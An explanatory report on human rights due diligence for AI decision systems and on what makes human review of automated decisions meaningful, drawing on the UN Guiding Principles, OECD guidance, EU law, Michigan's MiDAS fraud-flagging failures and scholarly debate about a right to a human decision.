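# Human rights due diligence for AI systems and meaningful human involvement in automated decisions

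## What human rights due diligence is and who must carry it out

Human rights due diligence is the ongoing process by which a state or company identifies the harm it does or might do to people's rights, prevents what it can, tracks whether the prevention works, and accounts for the result. It predates modern AI and also applies to industries such as mining and clothing manufacturing. In AI, it matters most for systems that make or shape decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit, a loan, a job interview or a visa.

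Suppose a woman applies to her city for housing benefit. Software that the city bought from a private company compares her application with past ones and flags it as likely fraud. A clerk with forty more files to clear that afternoon sees the flag and refuses the claim. The refusal letter mentions "inconsistencies", but when she rings the office, nobody can tell her what they were.

The company that built the software is the *developer*. The city, which uses it on people, is the *deployer*, and the woman is the *affected person*. The clerk is the *reviewer*, who checks the machine's output before or after it takes effect. On paper, the fraud flag is *decision support*, an output that a person should weigh before deciding. An *automated decision* is one that a machine makes without meaningful human involvement. Involvement is meaningful when it comes from someone with the information, competence,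 time and authority to reach a different decision. If the clerk lacked any of these, the refusal was an automated decision, even if the city calls it something else. *Opacity* means that the people who use an output, or who live with its consequences, cannot find out why the system produced it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. *Human oversight* covers all the ways people monitor, correct or stop an AI system, including the clerk's review of single files.

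At least three parties contributed to the refusal: the city, the developer, and the state whose laws govern both. Most accounts of what each owes the woman start from the same document.

### The UN Guiding Principles

A special representative of the UN Secretary-General drafted the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, and the UN's main intergovernmental human rights body, the Human Rights Council, endorsed them in June 2011. The principles have three parts: the state's duty to protect human rights, the company's responsibility to respect them, and access to remedy for people whose rights have been violated.

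The duty to protect requires a state to protect people from harm by third parties, including companies. A state meets it by passing and enforcing laws, investigating abuse, punishing it and providing redress. The duty is a standard of conduct, so a state is not automatically responsible for everything a private firm does. It breaches its obligations when it fails to take appropriate steps or when the firm's acts are attributable to the state. States keep their human rights obligations when they contract out a public service to a company, and they need enough oversight of the contractor to meet them, so the city still has these obligations to the woman when it uses a supplier.

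The United Nations principles describe companies' *responsibility* to respect human rights as a global standard of expected conduct, distinct from legal liability, which national law mostly determines. It applies to every company, whatever its size or sector, and covers all internationally recognised rights. It also goes beyond compliance with local law, so a developer does not meet it merely because no law prohibited the product. Good works elsewhere do not make up for a failure to respect rights. A small company can use simpler procedures than a large one, unless its impacts are severe. This exception matters for software because a company of ten people can sell a scoring model to two hundred cities. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects, and whether they can be restored to the position they were in before.

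Access to remedy means that people whose rights are breached should have an effective way to get the harm put right. For companies, this means having processes to remedy harm they cause or contribute to.

Due diligence is how a company finds out whether it is meeting its responsibility. It has four steps, which the developer of the housing software might take as follows. The developer *assesses* impacts by identifying whom the software could affect, which rights are at stake (here social security, privacy and equal treatment) and how the software could harm them. As part of this step, it consults benefit claimants directly or, where it cannot reach them, credible substitutes such as civil society groups. It then *acts on the findings*, which requires someone at the right level to have the responsibility and budget to change the product. It *tracks* whether the change worked, using both figures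 and accounts from people outside the company. Finally, it *communicates* what it did in enough detail for outsiders to judge whether the response was adequate.

Human rights due diligence differs in two ways from the due diligence a buyer performs before acquiring a firm. First, it examines risks to the people affected, so a company may include it in its ordinary risk management only if that process looks beyond risks to the company itself. Second, it continues after a contract is signed. The United Nations principles call for it to start as early as possible, even while the parties are structuring a contract, and for new assessments before major changes and periodically afterwards. On a natural reading, a retrained model or a new group of claimants would count as a major change.

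### Causing harm, contributing to it, being linked to it

What a company should do about a harm depends on how it is involved. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) illustrates each type of involvement with hypothetical AI cases.

A company *causes* harm when its own activity is enough to produce it. In the OECD's example, a firm trains a generative model partly on personal information that users typed into it, without properly telling them, and fails to stop the model from leaking that information in its answers. The firm should stop these practices and repair the damage already done.

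A company *contributes* to harm when it substantially facilitates or encourages harm by someone else, or when its activity combines with another's to produce harm. In the OECD's example, a developer sells a system that monitors workers through cameras, emails and office software, and can flag fatigue or frequent criticism of the employer. The buyer, which has a record of fines for union busting, uses the results to identify and dismiss employees it believes are organising a union. The developer has contributed because the intended use was likely to do harm, the design lacked sufficient safeguards, and the customer's history made abuse more likely. In a second version, a university obtains the same system for a study of productivity and quietly uses it to monitor its own staff. The developer has not contributed in this case, because the stated purpose was harmless and nothing suggested that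 the customer was high risk.

*Direct linkage* is the weakest form of involvement in a harm. Suppose a company developing a tool to detect skin cancer buys its training images from a supplier whose workers label thousands of them, many graphic, with no psychological support. A business relationship links the developer's product to the damage to those workers' mental health, though the developer neither caused nor contributed to it. The developer should use its leverage, meaning its ability to change the supplier's conduct, and try to build more if it has little. If that fails, under the United Nations principles it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing whether leaving would itself hurt people.

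In the housing case, the city caused the harm by refusing the claim. Whether the developer contributed is harder to settle. If it sold a flag with no reasons attached, knowing that clerks would have two minutes per file, the argument that it contributed looks strong. If it supplied reasons and warned against refusing anyone on the flag alone, and the city removed both the reasons and the warning, the argument is weak. The distinction matters because a company that contributes should help to repair the harm, while a company with only a direct link is not expected to provide the remedy itself. The OECD also says that a company's involvement can change over time. A developer that learns how its customers use the flag and keeps selling it unchanged is more likely to count as contributing than it was at the first sale.

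### Due diligence as an obligation of states

The four steps were written for companies, but many of the most consequential systems belong to governments. On 18 June 2026, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, the UN human rights office published a study of states' own obligations throughout the life of an AI system. The office presented it to the Human Rights Council eight days later as document A/HRC/62/33 (Human Rights Council, 2026).

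Its main thesis is that the long-standing obligation of due diligence extends to AI. García Salamanca, in *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, traces the legal argument. It starts with the Trail Smelter arbitration, which held Canada liable for fumes that drifted from a smelter into the United States, and the Corfu Channel case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships of mines in its waters. It ends with the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' May 2025 advisory opinion on the climate emergency. The UN office takes a standard of "enhanced" due diligence from that opinion and applies it to AI. The standard includes forward-looking risk assessment based on the best available science, independent monitoring, transparency and access to remedy.

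A state must act on foreseeable harm, meaning harm that it knew of or ought to have known of. Researchers have documented biased outputs and automation-driven errors so thoroughly that a state can no longer credibly claim ignorance. In the case of the woman refused housing benefit, the city is judged on whether a competent authority would have checked the software. If the test required actual knowledge, the city could argue that nobody had told it the software was unreliable.

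The office identifies four features of AI that make due diligence difficult, and in García Salamanca's account it treats them as reasons to expect more of states:

- *Opacity.* Officials cannot easily foresee or trace a harm when they cannot find out why a system produced an output. The problem grows with agentic AI, in which several systems act with some autonomy and respond to one another.
- *Scale.* An automated decision can reach a whole population quickly, and small error rates spread with it. If a fraud model wrongly flags one percent of a million claims, ten thousand people are under suspicion before anyone has noticed a pattern.
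- *Data hunger.* The systems depend on intrusive collection of personal data, and sometimes on correlations with no causal connection to the thing they are supposed to predict.
- *Fragmented supply chains.* Hardware makers, cloud providers, data brokers, labelling contractors and deployers may sit in different countries, so that no single state oversees the whole system.

The office says a state may have to refrain from using an AI system in areas such as policing, migration, welfare or military use if it cannot adequately assess or reduce the risks. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* reports that the office also wants public registers of the AI systems that governments use, published impact assessments, a right to contest AI-assisted decisions and access to human review. The office singles out public procurement as a gap because governments often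 buy AI under contracts that carry no binding human rights standards. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights had covered procurement in a report a year earlier.

García Salamanca interprets foreseeability and precaution together as shifting the burden of proof, so that the state would have to show that a system is safe to use, instead of the affected person having to show that it did harm. That would be a large change for someone who cannot inspect the software that flagged her. But this is a commentator's interpretation of the standard, and courts would have to adopt it before she could rely on it. He also notes that the study has little on what happens when a state lacks the will or the technical capacity to comply. The study ends by inviting governments to use the office's advisory services and proposes no binding way to enforce compliance.

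### Guidance for companies and for the UN itself

The OECD guidance that supplied the examples above is the most detailed attempt so far to turn the general process into instructions for AI. The OECD launched it at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, according to AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. Its framework covers nearly the same content as the UN's, but has six steps instead of four. The OECD includes adopting policies and management systems as the first step and remedy as the last, while the UN principles treat both as requirements separate from due diligence.

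The guidance sorts companies by activity into suppliers of inputs (data, computing power, capital), companies that design, build, distribute or operate AI systems, and companies that use AI in their own business. One company can belong to several groups. The OECD places "deploying" with the building and distributing activities, and calls a bank that screens loan applicants with bought software a "user". This report calls such a bank a deployer.

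Much of the guidance's practical advice is about which systems to assess first. A company with hundreds of AI systems can give each new one a short questionnaire and reserve deep assessment for those that show signs of high risk. The guidance lists uses that existing frameworks treat as potentially high risk, including sorting job applications, granting or revoking access to essential services, informing sentencing and deciding asylum claims. Companies should prioritise among these by considering both the severity and the likelihood of harm. The guidance also says developers should review how people will use and oversee the system's output. For the clerk in the housing office, that review would have to cover how long the clerk spends on a file.

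Trade unions and civil society groups welcomed the guidance with reservations. Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* reports that the OECD's trade union committee objected to its "risk-agnostic" approach, which describes a process without concrete recommendations on particular dangers such as violations of labour rights. OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* called the failure to identify the many human and environmental risks of AI a serious gap, but still judged the guidance a useful resource. The OECD explains that a fixed list of risks would become outdated. That is a fair point about a fast-moving technology, but wrongful refusals and discriminatory scoring are unlikely to disappear, and a company new to the subject could follow all six steps without being told to look for them. OECD Watch also regretted that the guidance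 does not address governments' use of AI. The guidance is written for enterprises, so a city welfare office is not among its intended readers, even though its list of high-risk uses includes access to public services.

UN agencies that register refugees or distribute food make decisions that greatly affect people, but they are neither states nor companies. In May 2024 the Secretary-General issued guidance for all UN entities, *Human Rights Due Diligence for Digital Technology Use*. It covers the whole life of a digital technology, from conception and design to purchase and use. It builds on a June 2023 decision by the UN's Executive Committee to expand human rights due diligence across the organisation.

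### Which duties bind

States are bound by human rights law, above all by the treaties they have ratified, such as the two international covenants of 1966. The UN human rights office's study has no legal force of its own. It interprets obligations that states already have, and its authority depends on how well it persuades courts and governments. The same is true of Resolution 63/15, which the Human Rights Council adopted without a vote on 6 October 2026. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?* describes it as the Council's first detailed resolution devoted solely to the effects of AI on human rights. The resolution's preamble calls for due diligence and impact assessment by states and businesses, and for "meaningful human oversight". No one can sue to enforce a preamble, but adoption without a vote makes it awkward for a government to claim later that it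 never accepted the need for these measures.

The UN principles and the OECD guidance are both voluntary for companies. The UN text states that it creates no new obligations in international law. The OECD standards have somewhat more institutional weight because governments have committed to promoting them and maintain National Contact Points, offices that handle complaints about alleged breaches. The OECD also warns companies against treating its guidance as a blueprint for legal compliance.

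Binding duties on companies come from legislation, and the European Union has gone furthest. The law firm Freshfields lists the EU's AI Act, its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive and national supply chain laws as imposing due diligence duties that cover some AI risks. These laws cover less and apply later than a reader might assume from that list.

The AI Act regulates developers (which it calls providers) and deployers, including public authorities. Its main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, and in July 2026 the EU postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices. Systems in service before the rules start to apply must comply only if their design later changes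 significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A European city that already runs a fraud model on housing claims may therefore have until that date to meet the high-risk rules, though its duties under human rights law already apply.

The due diligence directive comes closest to turning the UN principles into statute, since it requires companies to look for harm to human rights and the environment and to act on what they find. But in December 2025 EU lawmakers agreed to limit it to companies with more than 5,000 employees and a net turnover above €1.5 billion, with compliance due from July 2029. It does not cover public authorities. Beyond a company's own operations and its suppliers, it extends mainly to distribution, transport and storage, which leaves out most of what a customer does to people with software it has bought.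 The developer in the OECD's surveillance example would be contributing to harm under the voluntary standard, but the directive might not require it to examine its customer.

Elsewhere the rules vary widely. The UN human rights office cites South Korea's AI Basic Act as an emerging model alongside the European laws. A report by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, summarised by ReliefWeb, found that states were moving from voluntary guidelines to binding legislation, but that the resulting rules were fragmented, with broad exceptions and no shared definitions.

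### The paperwork objection

A long-standing complaint about due diligence is that it turns into paperwork. A company can produce a document for every step without changing what happens to anyone. Human review of automated decisions is especially prone to this. In the example, the woman would still have received her refusal even if the city had a policy on human oversight, a training record for the clerk and a log showing that a person had opened every flagged file.

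Part of the trouble is that "due diligence" has two meanings. Human rights lawyers understand it as a standard of conduct a party must meet to fulfil an obligation, while business people understand it as a process for managing risk. The UN text uses both meanings without explaining how they relate, according to a critique excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The concept of 'due diligence' in the UN Guiding Principles*. A company can therefore complete the process and believe it has met the standard.

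Staffing data give this worry some support. Petterson cites a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 17 percent of respondents at organisations that regularly use AI reported a fall in staff numbers in their risk, legal and compliance units, and 26 percent expected a fall over the next year. These figures don't measure how well the remaining staff do the work, but they suggest that some companies are relying more on AI while employing fewer people who might question it.

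Defenders of due diligence can reply that paperwork alone does not meet the texts' definition of it. The United Nations principles require companies to track whether their responses work, using feedback from the people affected, and state that due diligence will not by itself absolve a company of liability for harm. The OECD expects companies to measure progress against "outcome-oriented and time-bound targets". The documents are also useful in practice, because without a record of what a deployer knew and did, an affected person or a court has very little basis for holding it accountable.

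The reply is correct as a reading of the texts, but its force in practice depends on whether anyone outside the organisation can compare the record with the results. The voluntary instruments mostly leave that comparison to the organisation itself. For the housing office, the best evidence would be how often clerks overturn a flag and how often they are right to do so, but a city can satisfy many auditors without collecting either figure.

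## Why protecting rights requires that people can intervene

From October 2013 to August 2015, a computer system in Michigan decided on its own whether people claiming unemployment benefits had committed fraud. State officials later reviewed tens of thousands of fraud findings, including many in which staff had some part, and counted the mistakes. Their counts give a rough idea of what human involvement added.

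### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency adopted the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) after a financial crisis. The agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the technology policy programme University of Michigan STPP (2024). The law professor Steve Gray told Michigan Public (2015) that MiDAS replaced human adjudicators.

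*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how MiDAS worked. The system flagged a claimant and sent an automated questionnaire, often to a mailbox the person was not checking. If the person did not answer, it charged them with fraud and began taking money from their tax refunds and wages. Government Technology reported that some of the claims MiDAS reviewed dated back to 2007.

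Many false accusations arose because the agency averaged a worker's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose a man earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a thirteen-week quarter, loses his job, and claims benefits for the other seven. His average is $500 a week, so he appears to have been working while he claimed. Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake with annual income.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud in under two years, and the state found that 93 percent of those it reviewed were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Dale (2023), writing as the agency's director, repeated this figure in a letter to the state auditor. The agency also reviewed about 28,000 cases that the computer had identified but in which staff had some involvement. By May 2017 it had checked 14,454 of these and overturned 6,872, or 47.5 percent, according to the Michigan Unemployment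 Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Crootof and colleagues give a later figure of 44 percent.

The gap between 93 and 44 percent suggests that staff caught many false flags, but it's unclear how many, because nobody assigned cases to staff at random. The cases that reached staff may have differed from the start, for example by including clearer evidence of fraud. The agency's phrase "some level of staff involvement" could mean anything from calling the claimant to clicking on a screen. Both figures also measure only how many findings of fraud were wrong. They don't cover fraud that the system missed or the error rate of human adjudicators before MiDAS. Still, a 44 percent error rate is far too high for accusations of fraud, so whatever the staff did was not enough.

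Errors from averaging wages accounted for 72 percent of the reversals made by May 2017, or almost 5,000 cases. Staff had taken part in all of these cases, but the errors still got through. Correcting the calculation once might have prevented most of them, which supports the argument for fixing the system rather than adding human involvement.

### Five arguments for human intervention

People give at least five reasons for wanting a human in an automated process, and some require much more human involvement than others. In the most demanding arrangement, a human makes the original decision. In a less demanding one, a human reviews the machine's output. In the least demanding, a human gets involved only when the affected person appeals.

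The most familiar reason is that machines get unusual cases wrong. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. That assumption is reasonable for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. Correcting such errors protects whichever right the decision affects, such as the right to health, housing or social security. An appeal is often enough to correct them, without a human making every decision, because the affected person tends to know the fact that the machine lacks. But the patient in this example needs a human reviewer before treatment starts, because an appeal can't undo an operation.

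People have a separate interest in being heard before a decision is made. Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees a fair hearing in courts and tribunals, and US constitutional law requires notice and a chance to be heard before the state takes someone's property. Timing matters because a person whose wages the state is already taking still has rent to pay. A machine may propose the outcome, but a reviewer with the power to change it should consider the person's account before it takes effect. An appeal can protect the same interest only if the state suspends the decision until the appeal is heard.

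People also need to know the reasons for a decision, because they cannot contest grounds they have not been told. Giving reasons therefore supports both the right to a fair hearing and the right to an effective remedy, which Article 2(3) of the covenant protects. In Michigan, the state auditor found that the state's unemployment agency needed to explain better why it had accused people of fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Involving a human does not guarantee real reasons, because a clerk who does not know why the machine flagged a file can only guess afterwards.

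Under Nevada's plan for deciding contested unemployment claims, a tool drafts a ruling from the hearing transcript and the evidence, and a human referee signs or revises it. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-giving without reasoners* (2025) reports that the aim was to cut the process from three hours to five minutes. The claimant gets a hearing and a written ruling, but a referee can hardly reread the evidence in five minutes. The referee may therefore sign a ruling that reads well but whose reasoning no person has done. On the argument from reasons, the claimant needs a reviewer who understands the actual grounds for the ruling, or an appeal body that can demand them, but a human need not write the first draft.

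A fourth argument is that some identifiable person must answer for the result. This too serves the right to a remedy, since someone needs the authority to reverse the decision and repay the money. That person may be the official who approved the system and can switch it off, with appeals to a human in individual cases. Blaming the nearest reviewer can protect those responsible. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls someone blamed in this way a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Crootof and colleagues describe the USS *John S. McCain*, a US destroyer that collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. On the steering display, the type showing which station had control was so small that neither helmsman noticed the wrong station was steering. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, and nobody responsible for the technology faced any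 known consequence.

The last argument is that people have a claim to be treated as individuals, not only as members of a statistical group. It draws on dignity, equality before the law, and privacy, which the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights' *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021) connects to a person's freedom to make decisions about their own identity. In its strong form, the argument is that a machine judgment on a serious matter reduces a person to a data profile even when the result is correct, so a human would have to make every such decision. The weaker form requires only that someone can consider the person's own circumstances, through review or appeal. It is easier to defend because a human decision-maker may also judge people by category, for example when a clerk uses rules of thumb to get through many files quickly.

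### What the person is there to do

Lawmakers often require a "human in the loop", a person involved in a particular machine decision, without stating what that person should do. Crootof and colleagues object that nobody can then tell whether the person is doing it. They list nine roles, four of which match the arguments above: *corrective* (catching errors and bias), *justificatory* (giving reasons), *accountability*, and *dignitary* (being heard and being treated as an individual).

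The other five roles have less to do with the quality of a single decision. A person in a *resilience* role takes over when the system breaks down, as a pilot does when the autopilot fails. Someone in a *friction* role slows a process that would otherwise do damage too fast, and someone in an *interface* role helps people use the system. A *warm body* is there to preserve a job. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (2026) explains that this is one reason US unions campaign for human-in-the-loop laws. A *stand-in* shows that somebody has done something about the risks of automation, whether or not it helps. The three scholars suspect that many humans in the loop are stand-ins.

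One person can hold several roles, and they may conflict. A city might describe its housing clerk as an error-corrector but allow only two minutes per file, which leaves time for little more than a stand-in role. A call-centre worker who explains refusals politely but cannot change them has an interface role, even if the city calls it review.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) asked what must be true of a whole system for humans to control it. They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons, where campaigners had demanded "meaningful human control" without defining it. A soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little. The soldier may lack the information to choose otherwise, or may not understand what the weapon can do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started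 from a theory of moral responsibility in which people control an action when it responds to reasons in the right way, and derived two necessary conditions for meaningful human control from that theory.

The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. MiDAS failed this condition because penalties for benefit fraud are meant for people who cheated, but the system responded to mismatches that averaging could create from honest claims. The *tracing* condition requires that every outcome can be traced to at least one human involved in designing or operating the system. For tracing to mean much, that person has to understand what the system does and their own responsibility for it. Even if managers had signed the contract, MiDAS also failed this condition if nobody at the agency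 understood what averaging would do to people who had worked for part of a quarter.

Neither condition requires a person to review each case. A well-designed automatic system with an informed official in charge could satisfy both, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that high autonomy and human control are compatible. But their account has a gap when decisions are about people, because tracking and tracing concern those who build and run the system, and someone wrongly accused needs a different kind of control. In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026), a UK government science adviser writing in a personal capacity, lists what the accused person would need: to know that AI was involved, to understand enough to challenge it, and to have somewhere effective to take the challenge.

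### The case against a right to a human decision

Governments with authority over most of the world's population have endorsed human review of important AI decisions, according to *The right to human decision*, a 2026 conference paper. The law professor Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, thinks this approach is a mistake. People choose the data and goals of every algorithm, so every machine decision already involves some human judgment. A right to a human decision must therefore mean a right to human judgment after the machine has classified someone, and Huq doubts that this extra step does enough good to justify a general right.

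He starts with accuracy, which courts treat as a property of a whole process. Criminal courts convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, knowing that some convictions will be wrong. By that standard, a reviewer who corrects one error and introduces two has made the process less fair. In 2005 the US Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines, which had worked like a simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Research on probation officers found that predictions of reoffending became less accurate when officers overrode a risk-assessment tool. Richard Berk and colleagues estimated that using a model at arraignments for domestic violence could cut the share of released defendants who reoffend from 20 percent to 10 percent.

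Human prejudice is also hard to correct, because a welfare office would have to change the habits of each official, whereas a developer can correct a biased model once for everyone. Algorithms have biases too, but Huq argues that going back to more error-prone humans can reproduce the same unequal pattern with more mistakes.

Huq considers the most sympathetic kind of case, that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious official looked into it. Huq accepts that the machine was wrong, but argues that a right of appeal would also attract people whom the machine had refused correctly. Some of them would lie, and the official hearing the appeals could not reliably tell the two groups apart. People with money and education would probably appeal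 more often. Each mistaken reversal does harm, such as a violent crime by someone released on bail or the loss of a benefit that should have gone to a needier family. Where the law allows only a fixed list of facts to count, as with speed limits, a new explanation changes nothing. Hearing individual appeals also takes time away from testing the system for errors that affect thousands.

Huq does not think that dignity favours human decision-makers either. A welfare claimant may find it more humiliating to expose her life to a hurried and perhaps hostile stranger than to fill in a form that a machine reads. He adds that states often act without giving reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case, and that a model's designers have already built their reasons into it, in a general form that is hard to adjust to one person's disadvantage. He instead proposes a "right to a well-calibrated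 machine decision", enforceable in court, which would require sound training data and compliance with common industry standards.

Later evidence also shows that adding a human can make decisions less accurate. KMWorld's *Humans in Loops, Flows, and Dialogues* cites a review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues in which AI alone detected fake hotel reviews substantially better than AI and a human together. Huq's evidence ends in 2019, and AI systems have become far more capable since, so his argument from accuracy is probably stronger now.

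### What accuracy leaves out

Suppose that 1% of a model's fraud findings are wrong, compared with 5% of human clerks' findings. Huq would choose the model, and he would be right on accuracy. But however low the error rate, a person the model wrongly accuses still needs to know why it happened, a chance to produce her payslips, and someone to return her money. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, add that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations, which are left out when flawed humans are compared with better machines.

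The reply is strongest on the hearing. Huq's point about closed lists of facts holds only if the machine has those facts right. In Michigan, a claimant's earnings in a given week were the sort of fact such a list would include, but the system got them wrong, and the claimant was often best placed to correct the error.

Appeals can also reveal faults in the whole system, so spending on them does not simply take money away from testing. In February 2016, well before the agency's review produced the 93 percent figure, Michigan's auditor found that only 8 percent of appeals had upheld the fraud finding, according to OPEN MINDS's *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People who appeal are more likely than others to be innocent, so appeals overstate the general error rate, but the result was still alarming. Huq allows that individual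 complaints may help diagnose systemic problems, but he gives this less weight than the Michigan case suggests it deserves.

Huq's own reasoning also limits his argument. He accepts that statistical evidence is adequate for predictions, such as whether someone will reoffend, but weaker for findings about what someone did, especially when the purpose is to deter or to blame. Such evidence can be the same whether or not the finding is true. For example, if a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time, its owner can bet from another room that the screen is blue, but would have the same evidence if it were red. A friend looking at the screen can see that it is blue. Huq regards findings about the past as a minor exception because most government uses of machine learning were predictions. A finding of fraud is an accusation about the past, so MiDAS falls within the exception. Huq also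 holds that machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical component, which would seem to include deciding whether a false statement was dishonest or an honest mistake.

Yet the reply does not prove that a human must make the first decision. A machine could give the actual reason for its finding, ask for payslips, and delay any penalty until they arrived. *How AI can learn from the law* (Cohen, Babic and colleagues, 2023) discusses putting humans in the loop only on appeal, which would answer much of Huq's objection to the cost of review. That design is weak because people need proper notice to appeal, and OPEN MINDS reports that the Michigan agency failed to give accused people such notice, so they could not appeal in time. Others will not appeal because they assume the computer is right. For a parking permit, an appeal is probably enough. Before a state stops someone's income or accuses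 them of fraud, a reviewer should look at the case without waiting for an objection, even though reviewers often defer to the machine.

### Decisions that belong to human judges

In *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, a report to the General Assembly (A/80/169), the UN's independent expert on judges and lawyers concludes that the human right to an independent and impartial tribunal requires access to a human judge (Satterthwaite, 2025). The UN's Human Rights Committee treats the right to such a tribunal as absolute, so on this reading a state could not deny people a human judge to speed up cases. Satterthwaite applies this even to small claims, because the person bringing one may depend on the money.

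The judges Satterthwaite consulted agreed that AI must never replace a human in making final decisions, but their reasons differed. Some thought family cases needed human understanding, or that only a human verdict could respect a criminal defendant's dignity. Others argued that AI cannot reason and so cannot give a reasoned decision. This last argument is the weakest, since AI systems now produce long arguments that experts can check step by step. Pakistan's Supreme Court gave a better reason in a 2025 judgment that Satterthwaite quotes, writing that the legitimacy of justice rests on the belief that "a fellow human has truly listened, understood and acted with conscience". Greater accuracy alone would not enable AI to meet that requirement.

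Satterthwaite's position allows some use of AI in the courts. Brazil has more than 80 million cases awaiting judgment, and a tool called VICTOR does in seconds an admissibility check that takes a person 44 minutes. Some states are using or considering automated decisions, supervised by a human judge, for high-volume cases such as air passenger complaints. But Satterthwaite doubts that supervision is always enough. If a machine-written summary omits evidence, it can influence a judge who never learns that the evidence existed, and a judge who repeats the machine's work to check it loses the time that the machine saved. Any reviewer in a benefits office faces the same difficulty.

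Satterthwaite is interpreting the covenant, and states or courts may disagree with her. Her conclusion concerns tribunals, so it would not stop a city from automating its first decision on a housing claim. But if the city refuses the claim and the claimant can go to court, a right to a human judge means that at least one person with the power to overturn the refusal must hear the case.

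## Finding out whether a person really makes the decision

An organisation's policies usually name a human decision-maker, whether or not one exists. To find out who really decides, the organisation has to start from what its machines do, first listing every point at which a machine's output affects a person. Someone then traces one real case from the first input to the final consequence and marks, at each point, who could have changed what happened.

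### Mapping the decision

The list should include outputs that nobody in the office thinks of as decisions, such as an online form that rejects an unfamiliar address, a score bought from another company, or the order in which files appear on a screen. Filters that remove cases early are the easiest to overlook because staff never see those cases. If an employer receives 1,000 job applications and its software passes 100 of them to a recruiter, the software alone has rejected the other 900, however carefully the recruiter reads the 100.

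A trace of the housing claim that the clerk refused after a fraud flag might look like this, with some invented detail:

| Point in the case | What the machine did | Who could have changed the result |
|---|---|---|
| Online form | Accepted her claim, but rejects any claim whose address is missing from the city's register | Nobody, since staff never see rejected forms |
| Identity check | Fetched a score from a credit agency, which was low because she had moved twice in a year | The agency; the clerk sees the score without the reasons for it |
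| Fraud model | Compared her claim with past ones and flagged it | The clerk, by disregarding the flag |
| Payment system | Put the claim on hold as soon as the flag appeared | A manager, but only if somebody asked |
| Decision screen | Offered "refuse" as the default | The clerk |
| Letter | Inserted the word "inconsistencies" from a template | Nobody, since no one at the office knew what it referred to |

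The clerk could have changed the result at only two of these points. The hold took effect before anyone looked at the claim, so the woman might already have been behind on her rent when the clerk opened her file. Even a clerk who judged every flag perfectly could not help the people whose forms the website had rejected.

A person's name belongs in the last column only if they saw the case in time to change the result and had the power to do so. Written procedures are a poor guide to this. System logs are better because they record when an output took effect and when somebody first opened the file. The staff who handle the cases are also a better source because they know which buttons they actually use. Tracing one case won't reveal everything, so it is worth also tracing a case that a filter removed and one in which a reviewer disagreed with the system's output. If the office can't find any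 case of disagreement, it should ask why.

Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*, a commentary on a case described below, recommends checking whether the system's output takes effect directly, when a person steps in, whether that person can see all the information and change the outcome, and whether the affected person gets specific reasons and an effective review.

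### Article 22 and its exceptions

In the European Union, the main legal test is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general privacy law. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the principle behind it to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. A 1995 EU directive extended the principle to other decisions.

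Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's examples of decisions with similarly significant effects are automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without any human intervention.

The word "solely" in Article 22 causes most of the difficulty. If one click by an employee were enough to take a decision outside the article, the rule would protect almost nobody. The EU's data protection authorities therefore wrote in 2017 guidelines that human involvement must be more than "a token review". A decision still counts as solely automated if the reviewer approves every score. According to Kaamel, the guidelines also call for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the result and who examines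 the data on the individual case.

The authorities read Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organisation must comply even if nobody complains. An organisation may make a solely automated decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards. An organisation can use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, in these decisions only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest. Other articles of the GDPR require the organisation to tell people about the logic involved.

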